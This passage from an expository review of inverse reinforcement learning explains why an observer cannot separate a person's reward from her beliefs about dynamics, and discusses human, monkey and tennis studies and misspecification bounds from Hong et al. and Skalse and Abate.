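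The same is true of any single choice in which the reward depends only on the outcome and beliefs can be anything. A soft-optimal person's choices depend only on the differences between her options' expected rewards. If she expects an option to earn 3 less than the best outcome, the observer can reverse the reward and suppose she expects that option to earn 3 less than the best outcome under the reversed reward. The reversed reward has a range of the same size, so some belief always fits. If the observer assumes she is perfectly optimal rather than soft-optimal, the indifferent explanation also becomes possible again, because someone who thinks all the options are equal may choose any of them.

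Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds two particular cards. He is unlikely to hold them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and believe she will win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and believe he has the two cards because he has bet so confidently. Her call is rational in both cases, but her rewards and beliefs are opposite.

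Watching a person in more situations doesn't necessarily separate her reward from her beliefs. Suppose she presses buttons to choose between several pairs of places. Reversing both her belief about which button leads to which place and all her preferences leaves every predicted button press unchanged. But if the observer knows her preference between even one pair, only one of the two explanations fits.

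### Tasks with known rewards

Suppose the observer knows that A is worth 1 more to her than B, and she presses L 31% of the time. The log-odds are −0.8, so p − q must be −0.8, which means she believes the buttons are swapped. The observer now connects the same buttons to two new places, C and D. L leads to C 90% of the time, and R leads to C 10% of the time. She presses L 80% of the time, so the log-odds are 1.386. An observer who assumed she knew the wiring would divide this by 0.8 and conclude that she prefers C by 1.73. Dividing by −0.8, the value inferred from her earlier choices, gives −1.73, so she prefers D.

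This inference assumes that her belief about the buttons carries over from one task to the next. If she treats the second task as a new machine and forms a new belief about its buttons, −0.8 is the wrong number to divide by.

This inference also assumes a rationality constant of 1. If the constant is 2, her choices follow her beliefs more consistently, and the 31% implies a believed difference of only −0.4. The constant can't be below 0.8, because the believed difference would then have to be below −1. So the observer can be confident that she has the buttons backwards, but less confident about how strongly she holds that mistaken belief.

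A habit could also make her press L 31% of the time. Suppose she knows the true wiring, but her habit of reaching for the right-hand button adds 1.6 to the value of R. Her log-odds of pressing L are then 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, as before. To tell the two explanations apart, the observer can make B worth 1 more than A. She will then press L 69% of the time if she thinks the buttons are swapped, but 8% of the time if she is acting from habit.

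Known rewards are easiest to find in games and sports, where the rules define winning. In the tennis study that Rawat and Rust cite, for example, the researchers treat winning the game as the reward and estimate the servers' beliefs from where they aim.

### The same reward in several environments

Shaped rewards lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change, so watching someone under two sets of dynamics can rule out most of them. Cao and colleagues prove that if a person has the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, her behaviour in both determines that reward up to a constant. Watching her under two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough.

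This is possible because there are more equations than unknowns. With 100 states and four actions, each environment has 100 unknown state values, so the two together have 200. The reward calculated from the first environment must equal the reward calculated from the second for every state-action pair, which gives 400 equations.

But the equations may be redundant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if some non-trivial pair of shapings, one for each environment, gives the same reward in both. For example, suppose the experimenter rewires the buttons so that L always leads to A and R leads there 20% of the time. The difference between the buttons' probabilities of leading to A is still 0.8, so a person who wants A still presses L 80% of the time,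 just like someone who enjoys pressing it. Swapping the wires would distinguish the two people, because only the one who wants A would start pressing R more often.

The two records may also come from two people, as in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The observer then has to assume that both want the same thing.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments an observer should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Their algorithm first rotates through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information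 about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after the first phase, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are available. This guarantee covers the available environments, but the learned reward may still fail in an unfamiliar one if it depends on something that none of the available environments could reveal.

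The algorithm was tested on simulated experts. In one test it chose among ten environments, some much more unusual than others. When the reward learned from 100 demonstrations was used in 1,000 new environments, the resulting behaviour fell short by 0.136 in the worst case, compared with 0.196 for simple rotation and 0.244 for staying in one environment. In another test it chose among 100 mazes of 49 squares. A version without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotation did with 100.

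The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When the rest of the maze was open, the expert wandered evenly, which showed that all the squares it could reach had the same reward. But a person who didn't know about the walls would head for a goal and get stuck. An observer who assumed she knew about them could conclude that she liked the squares beside the wall.

Both Cao and colleagues and Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator knows the dynamics of every environment. The two buttons show what happens when she doesn't. Here the observer swaps the wires halfway through and assumes that she always knows the wiring:

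| What is true of her | Presses of L before the swap | Presses of L after the swap | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants A and always knows the wiring | 80% | 20% | She wants A |
| She wants B and always has the wiring backwards | 80% | 20% | She wants A |
| She wants A and doesn't notice the swap | 80% | 80% | She likes pressing L |
| She likes pressing L | 80% | 80% | She likes pressing L |

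The second environment distinguishes between rewards but not between beliefs. It may even make false beliefs more likely, since a person who has just received an object with unfamiliar friction hasn't had time to learn how it slides. Villin and colleagues allow for an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective or more random than the observer assumed. They prove that her shortfall adds an error that no number of demonstrations removes. But their proof covers only experts whose behaviour in every environment could be explained by a reward close to the real one. It doesn't cover the second row of the table, where the reward that explains the expert's behaviour is the opposite of the real one.

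### Asking and teaching

An observer can also ask her what the buttons do. If she says that L leads to A 10% of the time and R leads to A 90% of the time, the observer can put these numbers into the equation and conclude that she prefers B by 1.73. If she says 30% and 70%, the same presses imply that she prefers B by 3.47. Her answers therefore have to be numerically accurate for the observer to infer the strength of her preference, but to infer its direction, the observer only needs to know which button she believes is more likely to lead to B. In both cases, the observer assumes that she acts on the beliefs she reports.

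Teaching her the real dynamics can reveal both her reward and her earlier beliefs. Suppose she presses L 80% of the time before a lesson on the wiring and 20% afterwards. If the lesson worked, she now believes p − q is 0.8, and her log-odds of pressing L are −1.386, so she prefers B by 1.73. Given that preference, her earlier presses imply that she believed p − q was −0.8 before the lesson. Teaching also makes the results on several environments usable, because those results apply to someone who knows the dynamics.

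She has to trust the lesson fully, though. Suppose she only half trusts it and ends up with a believed difference of 0.4. She will then press L a third of the time, and an observer who assumes the lesson worked fully will conclude that she prefers B by 0.87, which is the right direction but half the true strength. The observer could tell that something was wrong, because a preference of 0.87 would require an earlier believed difference of −1.6, which is impossible.

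We can separate the poker players in a similar way. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she knows he has a weak hand, the Alice who wants money will call, and the one who wants to please him will fold. They add that reading her behaviour this way already relies on many normative assumptions. For instance, the observer assumes that seeing the cards changes what Alice believes but not what she wants.

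Each method depends on something that the original record can't confirm:

| Method | What it can reveal | What the observer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A task with a known reward | Her beliefs | She wants what the task rewards, and her beliefs carry over to other tasks |
| Several environments | Which reward she has, given her beliefs | She knows each environment, and her reward stays the same |
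| Asking what she expects | Her beliefs | She acts on the beliefs she reports |
| Teaching the real dynamics | Her reward, then her earlier beliefs | She learns the lesson, and it doesn't change what she wants |

Using several methods together makes the assumptions easier to check, since a wrong assumption will often produce a contradiction like the impossible −1.6. The theorem still applies to the combined record, because a planner that does the opposite of what she wants in every task, paid or unpaid, would fit all of it. But accepting that planner would mean believing that people who take money for reaching A are trying to avoid being paid.

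### Acting without an answer

Sometimes the observer has to act without being able to run another test. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, say that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the observed behaviour and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

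Suppose a machine can take the person at the buttons straight to A or B. She values one of them 1.73 more than the other, but the machine has no information about which. If it always picks A, she may lose 1.73. If it tosses a coin, she loses 0.87 on average whichever she prefers, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. Now suppose there is a third place that she values only 0.2 less than her favourite, whichever that is. If the machine takes her there, she never loses more than 0.2, and it needs no information about what she believed about the buttons.

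If the task is to report a reward rather than take an action, the safest report may be one that doesn't fit the behaviour. The midpoint between preferring A by 1.73 and preferring B by 1.73 is no preference, and a soft-optimal person with no preference would not press L 80% of the time.

### The pointers problem

All these methods describe reward and beliefs using the same list of states. The person and the observer agree on what A is, even if they disagree about which button leads to it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth questioned this assumption in a 2020 essay on the "pointers problem". He argues that people value things as their own models of the world represent them, including things they never observe directly. To act on those values, a machine has to find what in the real world, if anything, corresponds to the things in a person's model.

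Suppose a woman has put food out every night for ten years for a hedgehog she thinks of as an old friend. If a neighbour's cat has been eating the food, she has an ordinary false belief about dynamics. The observer can correct it and keep the reward, because she still wants to feed the hedgehog. But if several hedgehogs have visited over the years and she has taken them for one, the observer can't correct the belief and leave the reward as it was, because the animal she values exists only in her belief. Her reward might be for feeding whichever hedgehog turns up, for feeding the one that came first, or for having a companion. She has never had to choose between these, because in her model they are the same thing.

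One reply is to define her reward by what she sees, which she and the observer can both describe. That definition implies that a convincing mechanical hedgehog would satisfy her completely. She would probably disagree, and if she went out with a torch to check that the animal was real, that would be evidence that she cares about more than what she sees.

Another reply is that we could tell her the facts and see what she does. This would settle the matter if she already had a preference between the three readings. If she didn't, she would form one as she answered, and the way we told her could influence it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Schuman and Ludwig (1983) as evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

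In practice, a helper often doesn't need to separate the person's reward from her beliefs completely. The problem rarely arises with roads and buttons, which mean much the same to everyone. Even in the garden, all three readings support putting food out tonight. They would conflict if someone offered to find the first hedgehog and move it somewhere safer, because she would then have to decide whether that was the animal she cared about.

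## What tests with people and animals have found

Experimenters can look up a simulated user's beliefs but not a real person's. Studies of people and animals therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether an estimated belief predicts later actions or can be used to help someone do better.

### Landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, giving the researchers nine tasks with known rewards. They assumed a reward with a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying off the screen, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the landing site. Each participant learned the rules and had 9 to 18 practice attempts.

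Participants then made 45 attempts without help and 45 in which the machine used internal-to-real transfer to correct their key presses. The researchers varied which came first so that practice wouldn't favour either condition.

When a player received help before playing unassisted, the researchers could not yet estimate her beliefs from her own attempts, so they used a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted attempts. After she had played unassisted, they fitted a model to her attempts and checked that it matched the one they had used to help her.

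To estimate the players' beliefs, they drew 100 random versions of the game's physics, varying seven settings such as engine power and game speed, and fitted a probability to each version. Game speed mattered much more than the other settings, so they then varied it alone. The version that best explained the players' actions was slower than the real game. In a slower game, the forces are smaller and the spacecraft moves more gently, so the actions that led to crashes would have been closer to optimal.

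The help had a large effect. An analysis of variance gave F(1,11) = 109.58 for the success rate and F(1,11) = 126.33 for the crash rate. This means that the average change in each rate was about three times the standard deviation of the participants' changes, so almost everyone must have done better with help. Players also went from 18 actions per minute to 84.

Participants rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral:

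| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

Some of these ratings support the dynamics explanation. Without help, players were confident that they knew what to do, and they tended to agree that the game carried out their actions but not the actions they intended. The game would seem this way to someone who expected the wrong effects from the controls.

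### False beliefs or slow reactions

The players' improvement with help is weaker evidence of false beliefs than it seems, because the help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft is easier for anyone to land. Even a player who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't react in time would benefit. Reddy and colleagues compared their help with no help, but not with a machine that only slowed the spacecraft down.

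Slow reactions could also explain why the fitted game was slower than the real one. Suppose a player knows she must fire the engine 20 metres above the ground, but takes 0.3 seconds to react while falling at 20 metres per second. She fires at 14 metres and crashes. The observer's model of her includes no reaction time, so the observer has to look for physics in which 14 metres would have been high enough.

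The jump from 18 to 84 actions per minute shows that players could press keys much faster than they did without help, but they may still have needed more time to decide which key to press. Players without help also tended to disagree that they had improved, which fits this explanation. A false belief about the game's speed should weaken over dozens of attempts, since every crash is evidence against it.

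The reward is another possible source of error, because the researchers fixed it in advance. The players knew the rules, but they may have cared less about speed and tilt than the assumed reward implied. A player who cares only about landing between the flags has less reason to slow down early, and the observer could mistake her late braking for a belief that the game is slow. To test this, the researchers would have had to fit a reward to the players' actions while keeping the real physics, and compare that model with their own. They did compare their method with one that fits reward and beliefs together, but only on simulated users.

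Some of the reviewers in the three reviews the conference published of the paper by Reddy and colleagues raised similar objections. One argued that people who badly misunderstand the dynamics usually adapt their rewards accordingly, so a method should learn rewards and beliefs about the dynamics together. Another wanted a more principled way of combining false models with imperfect choice, and suggested adding a second task in the same game, such as hovering. This would have tested whether the estimated beliefs help reveal what a real person wants in a new task.

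The remaining reviewer asked why a user in the simulated grid experiments who had seen what the buttons did would still have a false belief about them. The reviewer wondered whether her mistakes might come only from having to choose under time pressure. This question is more serious for Lunar Lander, where real people had watched the spacecraft respond to their key presses for dozens of attempts.

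### Monkeys steering a cursor

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, included reaction delays in their model. They had published an early version of their method in 2013. Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor to targets through a brain-machine interface, which converted the activity of tens of neurons in the motor cortex into cursor movement. The researchers chose the conversion rule, so they knew the real dynamics exactly.

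One monkey's neural activity responded about 100 milliseconds after a new target appeared, and the other's after about 133, so the monkeys always saw the cursor slightly late. But their commands pointed at the target more accurately when measured from the cursor's current position than from the position the monkeys had last seen, which suggests that the monkeys were predicting where the cursor had gone.

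The monkeys reached nearly every target, in less than a second on average, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path. To find out why, Golub and colleagues assumed that each monkey always aimed straight at the target from where it thought the cursor was. They then looked for an internal model that made its neural activity consistent with this aim:

predicted state = Ã · previous predicted state + B̃ · neural activity + b̃

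The state is the cursor's position and velocity, and B̃ describes how the monkey expects each neuron's activity to affect the cursor's movement. The real rule has the same form but may have different numbers.

The researchers fitted the model to some trials and tested it on others. In the new trials, they calculated where each monkey expected the cursor to go, without using the target's position. These expected movements pointed at the target much more accurately than the real ones did. The false internal model accounted for about 65% of the cursor's error (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other).

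The researchers also tested two rival explanations. The first was that the monkeys knew the rule but couldn't produce the neural activity needed for some directions, but the gaps between the directions they did produce were typically less than a quarter of a degree. The second was that random noise made the fitted model look better than the real rule. In simulations of monkeys with a correct internal model and realistic noise, the errors were larger under the fitted model than under the real rule, whereas in the real data they were smaller.

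The fitted model also agreed with evidence that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. They had made no assumption about how fast the monkeys wanted to move, but the model implied that the monkeys were trying to hold the cursor steadier before a target appeared and move it faster afterwards. In 36 sessions with one monkey, the researchers changed the direction in which some neurons pushed the cursor. The monkey's internal model gradually shifted towards the new rule, then back when they restored the old one. We would expect a belief to respond to experience this way, although some mismatch remained even after the monkey had adapted.

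Behaviour alone would not have revealed the false model. When Golub and colleagues fitted internal models to the cursor's movements instead of the neural activity, the remaining errors were about as large as the cursor's own, or larger. This is because different neural activity can produce the same movement. For example, the cursor's speed to the right might be the sum of two neurons' activities, while the monkey expects it to be twice the activity of the first. Activities of 3 and 1 would produce a speed of 4, as would activities of 1 and 3, but the monkey would expect a speed of 6 in the first case and 2 in the second. Recording the neurons is necessary to tell these cases apart, because the cursor moves identically in both.

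The monkey experiment gives the strongest experimental support for the dynamics explanation among these studies, but like the Lunar Lander experiment, it depends on knowing the goal. If a monkey took a detour on purpose, the method would attribute the detour to a false belief. The researchers also found that several accounts of how the monkeys tracked the cursor fitted equally well, so the evidence is much better for what the monkeys expected each neuron to do than for how they made their predictions. Although the monkeys could move the cursor in every direction, they may not have been able to produce every pattern of neural activity that the real rule would have rewarded.

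Inverse rational control does not require recordings from an animal's brain, but the results so far come from simulations. For example, *Inverse POMDP* (Wu, 2018) recovered the assumptions of simulated foragers that performed suboptimally. This shows that the method works on agents that plan in the way it models, but not that real foragers plan that way.

### Asking people how objects move

Researchers can also ask people what they expect to happen, which leaves no reward to infer as long as people try to answer correctly.

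The work of Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981) helped motivate the Lunar Lander study. It is part of a line of research in which people draw the paths of moving objects, such as objects that roll off a cliff, fall from a moving aeroplane or leave a circular ramp. People make surprising and consistent mistakes. Many say that a ball leaving a curved tube will continue to curve, when it actually travels in a straight line. Another common mistake is to think that an object dropped from a moving aeroplane falls straight down.

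But people's answers depend on how the researcher asks. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at picking out the correct path in the curved-tube problem when they saw the ball moving than when they saw still pictures. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* contrasts the errors people make in drawing with their judgements about billiard balls and collisions. It argues that people have several systems of physical knowledge, some more accurate than others, and choose between them depending on the task.

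If so, we may not be able to infer much from the path someone draws about the beliefs she uses to control a moving object. Lunar Lander players watched the spacecraft move, just as the more accurate adults had watched the ball move. The drawing studies therefore make it plausible that people sometimes act on false beliefs about physics, but we can't infer from them whether the players did.

### Where professional tennis players serve

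Tennis is another task with a known reward, and professionals have practice and strong incentives to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) examines where servers aim: to the receiver's left, right or body. The data come from the Match Charting Project, a crowdsourced database of professional matches.

When two tennis players are in equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing strategy, all three serve directions must give the server the same chance of winning. Otherwise the server should use the best direction more often. Anderson and colleagues tested whether the chances were equal in ten pairings of elite men, and rejected this for seven pairings in one test and six in another.

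They then calculated how often a server would win a service game, the run of points in which one player keeps serving, if he knew the true chances and always chose the best direction. They did this for three degrees of foresight. The receiver's behaviour stays the same throughout:

| Server (against Djokovic) | Actual play | Best for this serve | Best for this point | Best for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
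| Nadal | 71.2% | 85.5% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Murray | 71.7% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 86.9% |
| Federer | 81.8% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 87.7% |

Planning for the whole game adds little to planning for the current point. Nadal and Murray would gain a lot from knowing the true chances, even if they considered only the current serve. Federer would gain almost nothing from this unless he also considered the second serve he gets after a fault.

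Anderson and colleagues also estimated what servers believed about their chances, assuming that they wanted to win and had one of three degrees of foresight. They compared the models using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. By their count, looking ahead within the point fitted best for four pairs, considering only the current serve for three, and planning for the whole game for one. For the other two pairs, a purely descriptive model with no goal did better than all three. They conclude that servers fall short mainly because their beliefs are wrong, not because they can't optimise.

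That conclusion is less secure for some players than for others. The model in which the server considers only the current serve fitted Federer's serves to Djokovic best, so a lack of foresight could account for some of his shortfall. But Anderson and colleagues point out that this model can partly reproduce foresight through its fitted beliefs.

The estimated beliefs also depend on how the model explains why a server varies his direction. The model's estimate of random error was very low, which implies that a server who uses all three directions thinks they are about equally good. But he may vary his serves because the receiver would otherwise learn to expect them. Anderson and colleagues accept that a receiver would adapt to the best strategies they calculated, which always pick one direction in a given situation. They also calculated mixed strategies that would be harder to detect, and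 these still improved on actual play.

Estimation error may exaggerate the gains. Suppose all three directions really win 65% of points, but by luck the recorded rates are 63%, 65% and 68%. A strategy that always picks the last direction will seem to gain 3 percentage points. Anderson and colleagues tested their strategies against 500 random variations of the estimated chances, but these varied around the same estimates, so the last direction would still have looked 3 points better on average. Choosing the strategy using some matches and scoring it on others would avoid this.

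Other researchers dispute that servers make much of a mistake. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, analysed nearly half a million tennis serves from more than 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to the equilibrium prediction, while women's were somewhat less close. The two results may be partly compatible, because Anderson and colleagues consider the whole service game, over which small advantages on each point add up. If a server's chance of winning each point rises from 50% to 55%, his chance of winning the game rises from 50% to 62.3%.

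### When the server enjoys the rally

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used data from the same project but held different things fixed. He assumed that servers know their true chances and choose perfectly, but that they may get more satisfaction from winning a long exchange than from winning with a serve the receiver can't return. He studied how much risk they take, not where they aim. A risky serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss. If a win by an unreturned serve is worth 1 and a win by a rally is worth β, the server maximises:

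chance of winning the point + (β − 1) × chance of winning it by a rally

If β is 1, the second term disappears and only winning matters. Of the 151 players, 119 had an estimated β above 1, and for 76 of them the difference from 1 was statistically significant. Three had a β significantly below 1. Dupuy estimates that without this preference, the share of points players win on their own serve would rise by 0.4 percentage points, and the share of matches they win by 2.4 percentage points. At the 2025 US Open, that would have been worth about $33,000 in expected prize money.

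To support this interpretation, Dupuy quotes players who talk about enjoying the game, and notes that top players spend about 90% of their training on rallies from the back of the court, even though servers win about 45% of their points with unreturned serves. Players may train this way because they enjoy rallies more, but it may also be because rallies need more practice.

The opposite explanation fits these choices equally well. Suppose a player has two possible second serves:

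| | Safe serve | Risky serve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it lands in | 95% | 85% |
| Chance of then winning outright | 15% | 28% |
| Chance of then winning a rally | 38% | 32% |
| Overall chance of winning the point | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Value to her if β is 1.1 | 0.540 | 0.537 |

She should choose the risky serve if she only wants to win and knows these chances, but the safe one if a rally win is worth 10% more to her. She should also choose the safe serve if she only wants to win but overestimates her chance of winning a rally by a tenth, believing it is 41.8% after a safe serve and 35.2% after a risky one. In that case, the last row gives what she believes her chances of winning are.

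This would hold for other numbers too, because β multiplies the chance of winning a rally at every level of risk. Dupuy calls the weighted sum the "perceived" probability of winning. His estimates therefore show how far servers depart from the choices that would win the most points, but not whether they do so because they love rallies or because they overestimate their chances of winning them.

Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want only to win and found that they hold false beliefs, whereas Dupuy assumed that their beliefs are true and found that they want more than to win. A brief search found no study that fits both a reward and beliefs to the same human data and compares the result with fitting either one alone. For the risk of a serve, even that comparison could not separate the two explanations unless the researchers also had evidence of how often the players expected to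 win their rallies.

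## What a wrong attribution does to the inferred reward

Picking the wrong explanation does little harm if it barely changes the inferred reward. Suppose a helper assumes that the person at the two buttons knows the wiring. The helper still takes her where she wants to go if she only overrates how reliable the buttons are, but takes her to the wrong place every time if she has them backwards.

Researchers disagree about how much errors in the observer's model of a person distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan conclude in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that inferred rewards become more accurate as models of people become more accurate. Skalse and Abate conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the observer's model can lead to very large errors in the inferred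 reward.

### A quirk that hides the reward

Hong and colleagues first prove that, for any task with continuous actions, any record of actions and any model of the person, they can construct a person whose real reward is far from the inferred one. This person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every reward, yet the squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest distance possible among the candidates. Each recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to an unlucky record.

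In their example, someone picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ). If θ is near 0 she likes low numbers, and if it is near 1 she likes high ones. Suppose the observer sees her pick 0.99 once, models her as noisily rational, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but people with this reward are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from a tiny range around 0.99. If the range is a trillionth wide, she picks from it only about once in 1,700 choices, so the model is almost right about her, but the observer's only evidence comes from that range.

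Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the recorded action exactly. Fifty more choices would usually show that she likes low numbers. To mislead the observer again, we would have to invent another person with a quirk at every number in the longer record.

### A bound on the error

They then prove a more encouraging result for people without such quirks:

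expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the observer's model predicts she would do given her real reward, averaged over the states she visits. The constant c comes from strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, to bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve can therefore have only one peak. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch back to vanilla as chocolate becomes more rewarding.

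Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to this. On a grid of nine squares, going up from the centre can be the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

The two buttons satisfy the condition as long as we limit how strong her preference can be. In each row below, she presses L 80% of the time and the observer, who assumes she knows the wiring, infers a preference for A of 1.73:

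| What she believes | Her real preference for A | Presses of L the observer would predict from it | Divergence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has more control than she does | 1.42 | 76% | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| She has less control than she does | 6.93 | 99.6% | 0.61 | 27.0 |
| The buttons are swapped | −1.73 | 20% | 0.83 | 12.0 |

The small divergence in the first row goes with a small error, as the bound requires. But the bound still allows the observer to get her preference backwards, as happens in the last row. If her preference can't be stronger than 1.73 in either direction, c is 0.102 and the bound for that row is 16.2, which is above the actual squared error of 12.0.

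### Demonstrators who underestimate slips

Hong and colleagues also derive a bound for false beliefs about dynamics. The divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max / (1 − γ)² × Δ

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed transition probabilities for any action. The divergence therefore can't grow faster than in proportion to Δ. But the constant can be enormous. In their own grid experiments, with five actions, a reward of 3 and γ at 0.98, it is 75,000. Misjudging the chance of a slip by one percentage point makes Δ 0.02, so the divergence could be as high as 1,500. Swapping the buttons, by comparison, produced a divergence of only 0.83. The bound is far too loose to reassure anyone, so the experiments matter more.

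They used three grids of 32 squares with walls, lava, a goal and a closer, safer waypoint. The simulated person got a reward of 3 for reaching the goal and 1 for stopping at the waypoint, and had a 30% chance at each step of moving in a direction she hadn't chosen. She underestimated this chance, so she was too willing to head for the goal. The observer estimated how much she valued the goal, assuming that she knew the true chance.

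In a simpler case, suppose the waypoint is worth 1 to her, the goal is worth 1.5, and she thinks she has an 80% chance of reaching the goal when she really has a 50% chance. She sets out for the goal because the attempt seems to be worth 1.2. If the observer assumes she knows the true odds and chooses optimally, it will conclude that the goal is worth at least 2 to her. A robot that acts on this estimate will take her past the waypoint, although the attempt is really worth only 0.75.

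In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally. Small divergences came with small reward errors. As the person's belief became less accurate, the reward error rose faster in one grid than in the other two, but so did the divergence. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the inaccuracy of her belief did. The researchers found the same pattern when the person was short-sighted instead of overconfident.

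They also found it in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. In one test the simulated pilots misjudged how much the spacecraft would accelerate, and in another they were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the recorded play of ten people. It often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways, apparently because the people didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers started with an observer model that assumed near-optimal play, then mixed in more and more of the imitation policy. The inferred location became steadily more accurate. This is an easy version of the problem because each step moved the observer model closer to the correct one. A researcher who adds a bias to a model of a real person can't be sure the change is an improvement.

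### What an observer can safely get wrong

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the observer's model leave the important features of the inferred reward intact. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes, g the one that describes the person, and R the person's reward. The observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). For f to be robust to misspecification with g, every such R′ must be equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f differs from g, that f can explain every policy g produces, and that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct.

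They use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order. The results for the three standard models are as follows:

| What the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
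| Boltzmann-rational choice | Any, if she may take every action and is likeliest to take the best ones | The wrong amount of randomness |
| Soft-optimal choice | No simple description | The wrong amount of randomness |

Mistakes about noise therefore do little harm. If the person at the buttons has a rationality constant of 2 and the observer assumes it is 1, the observer will infer a preference of 1.73 instead of 0.87, but will still take her to the right place. A strong habit or a false belief is more dangerous because it can make a bad action the most likely one.

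Mistakes about dynamics and discounting are also more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities she plans with, the inferred reward may not even have the same optimal policies as the real one. The proof covers any behavioural model that depends on an action's expected reward but not on how that reward is divided among the action's possible outcomes. A similar result holds if the observer has the wrong discount factor, as long as reward shaping leaves behaviour unchanged and her actions make some difference to what happens next. Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal choice all meet the conditions on behaviour in both results.

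In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate left open what happens when the observer is nearly right. They presumed that the inferred reward would then have similar optimal policies to the real one and rank policies similarly.

### Being nearly right about the dynamics

Skalse and Abate (2024) show that this isn't always true. They measure the error in a reward with a distance called STARC. To compare two rewards, they first remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping, and rescale both rewards to the same length. Then they take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

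They call a model ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within a distance ε of the real one. They prove that if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities at all, none of the standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The same is true if the observer is wrong about the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. So however small the mistake, the guarantee is no better than what one would expect from picking a reward at random.

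If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, the bonuses and penalties added by reward shaping no longer cancel out for the person being observed. Suppose the observer assumes γ is 0.9. A bonus of 90 now followed by a penalty of 100 at the next step then seems to make no difference, so the observer can't tell whether the person's reward includes them. But if the person's real γ is 0.95, the penalty is equivalent to losing 95 now, which leaves a net loss of 5. If the bonus and penalty are a thousand times larger, the net loss is 5,000. A smaller error in γ has the same effect if the bonus and penalty are large enough.

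To show what can go wrong with transition probabilities, Skalse and Abate compare a firm floor with a slippery one. On the slippery floor, someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. The other directions work in the same way. Here are two rewards that she could have:

| How she moves | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
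| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

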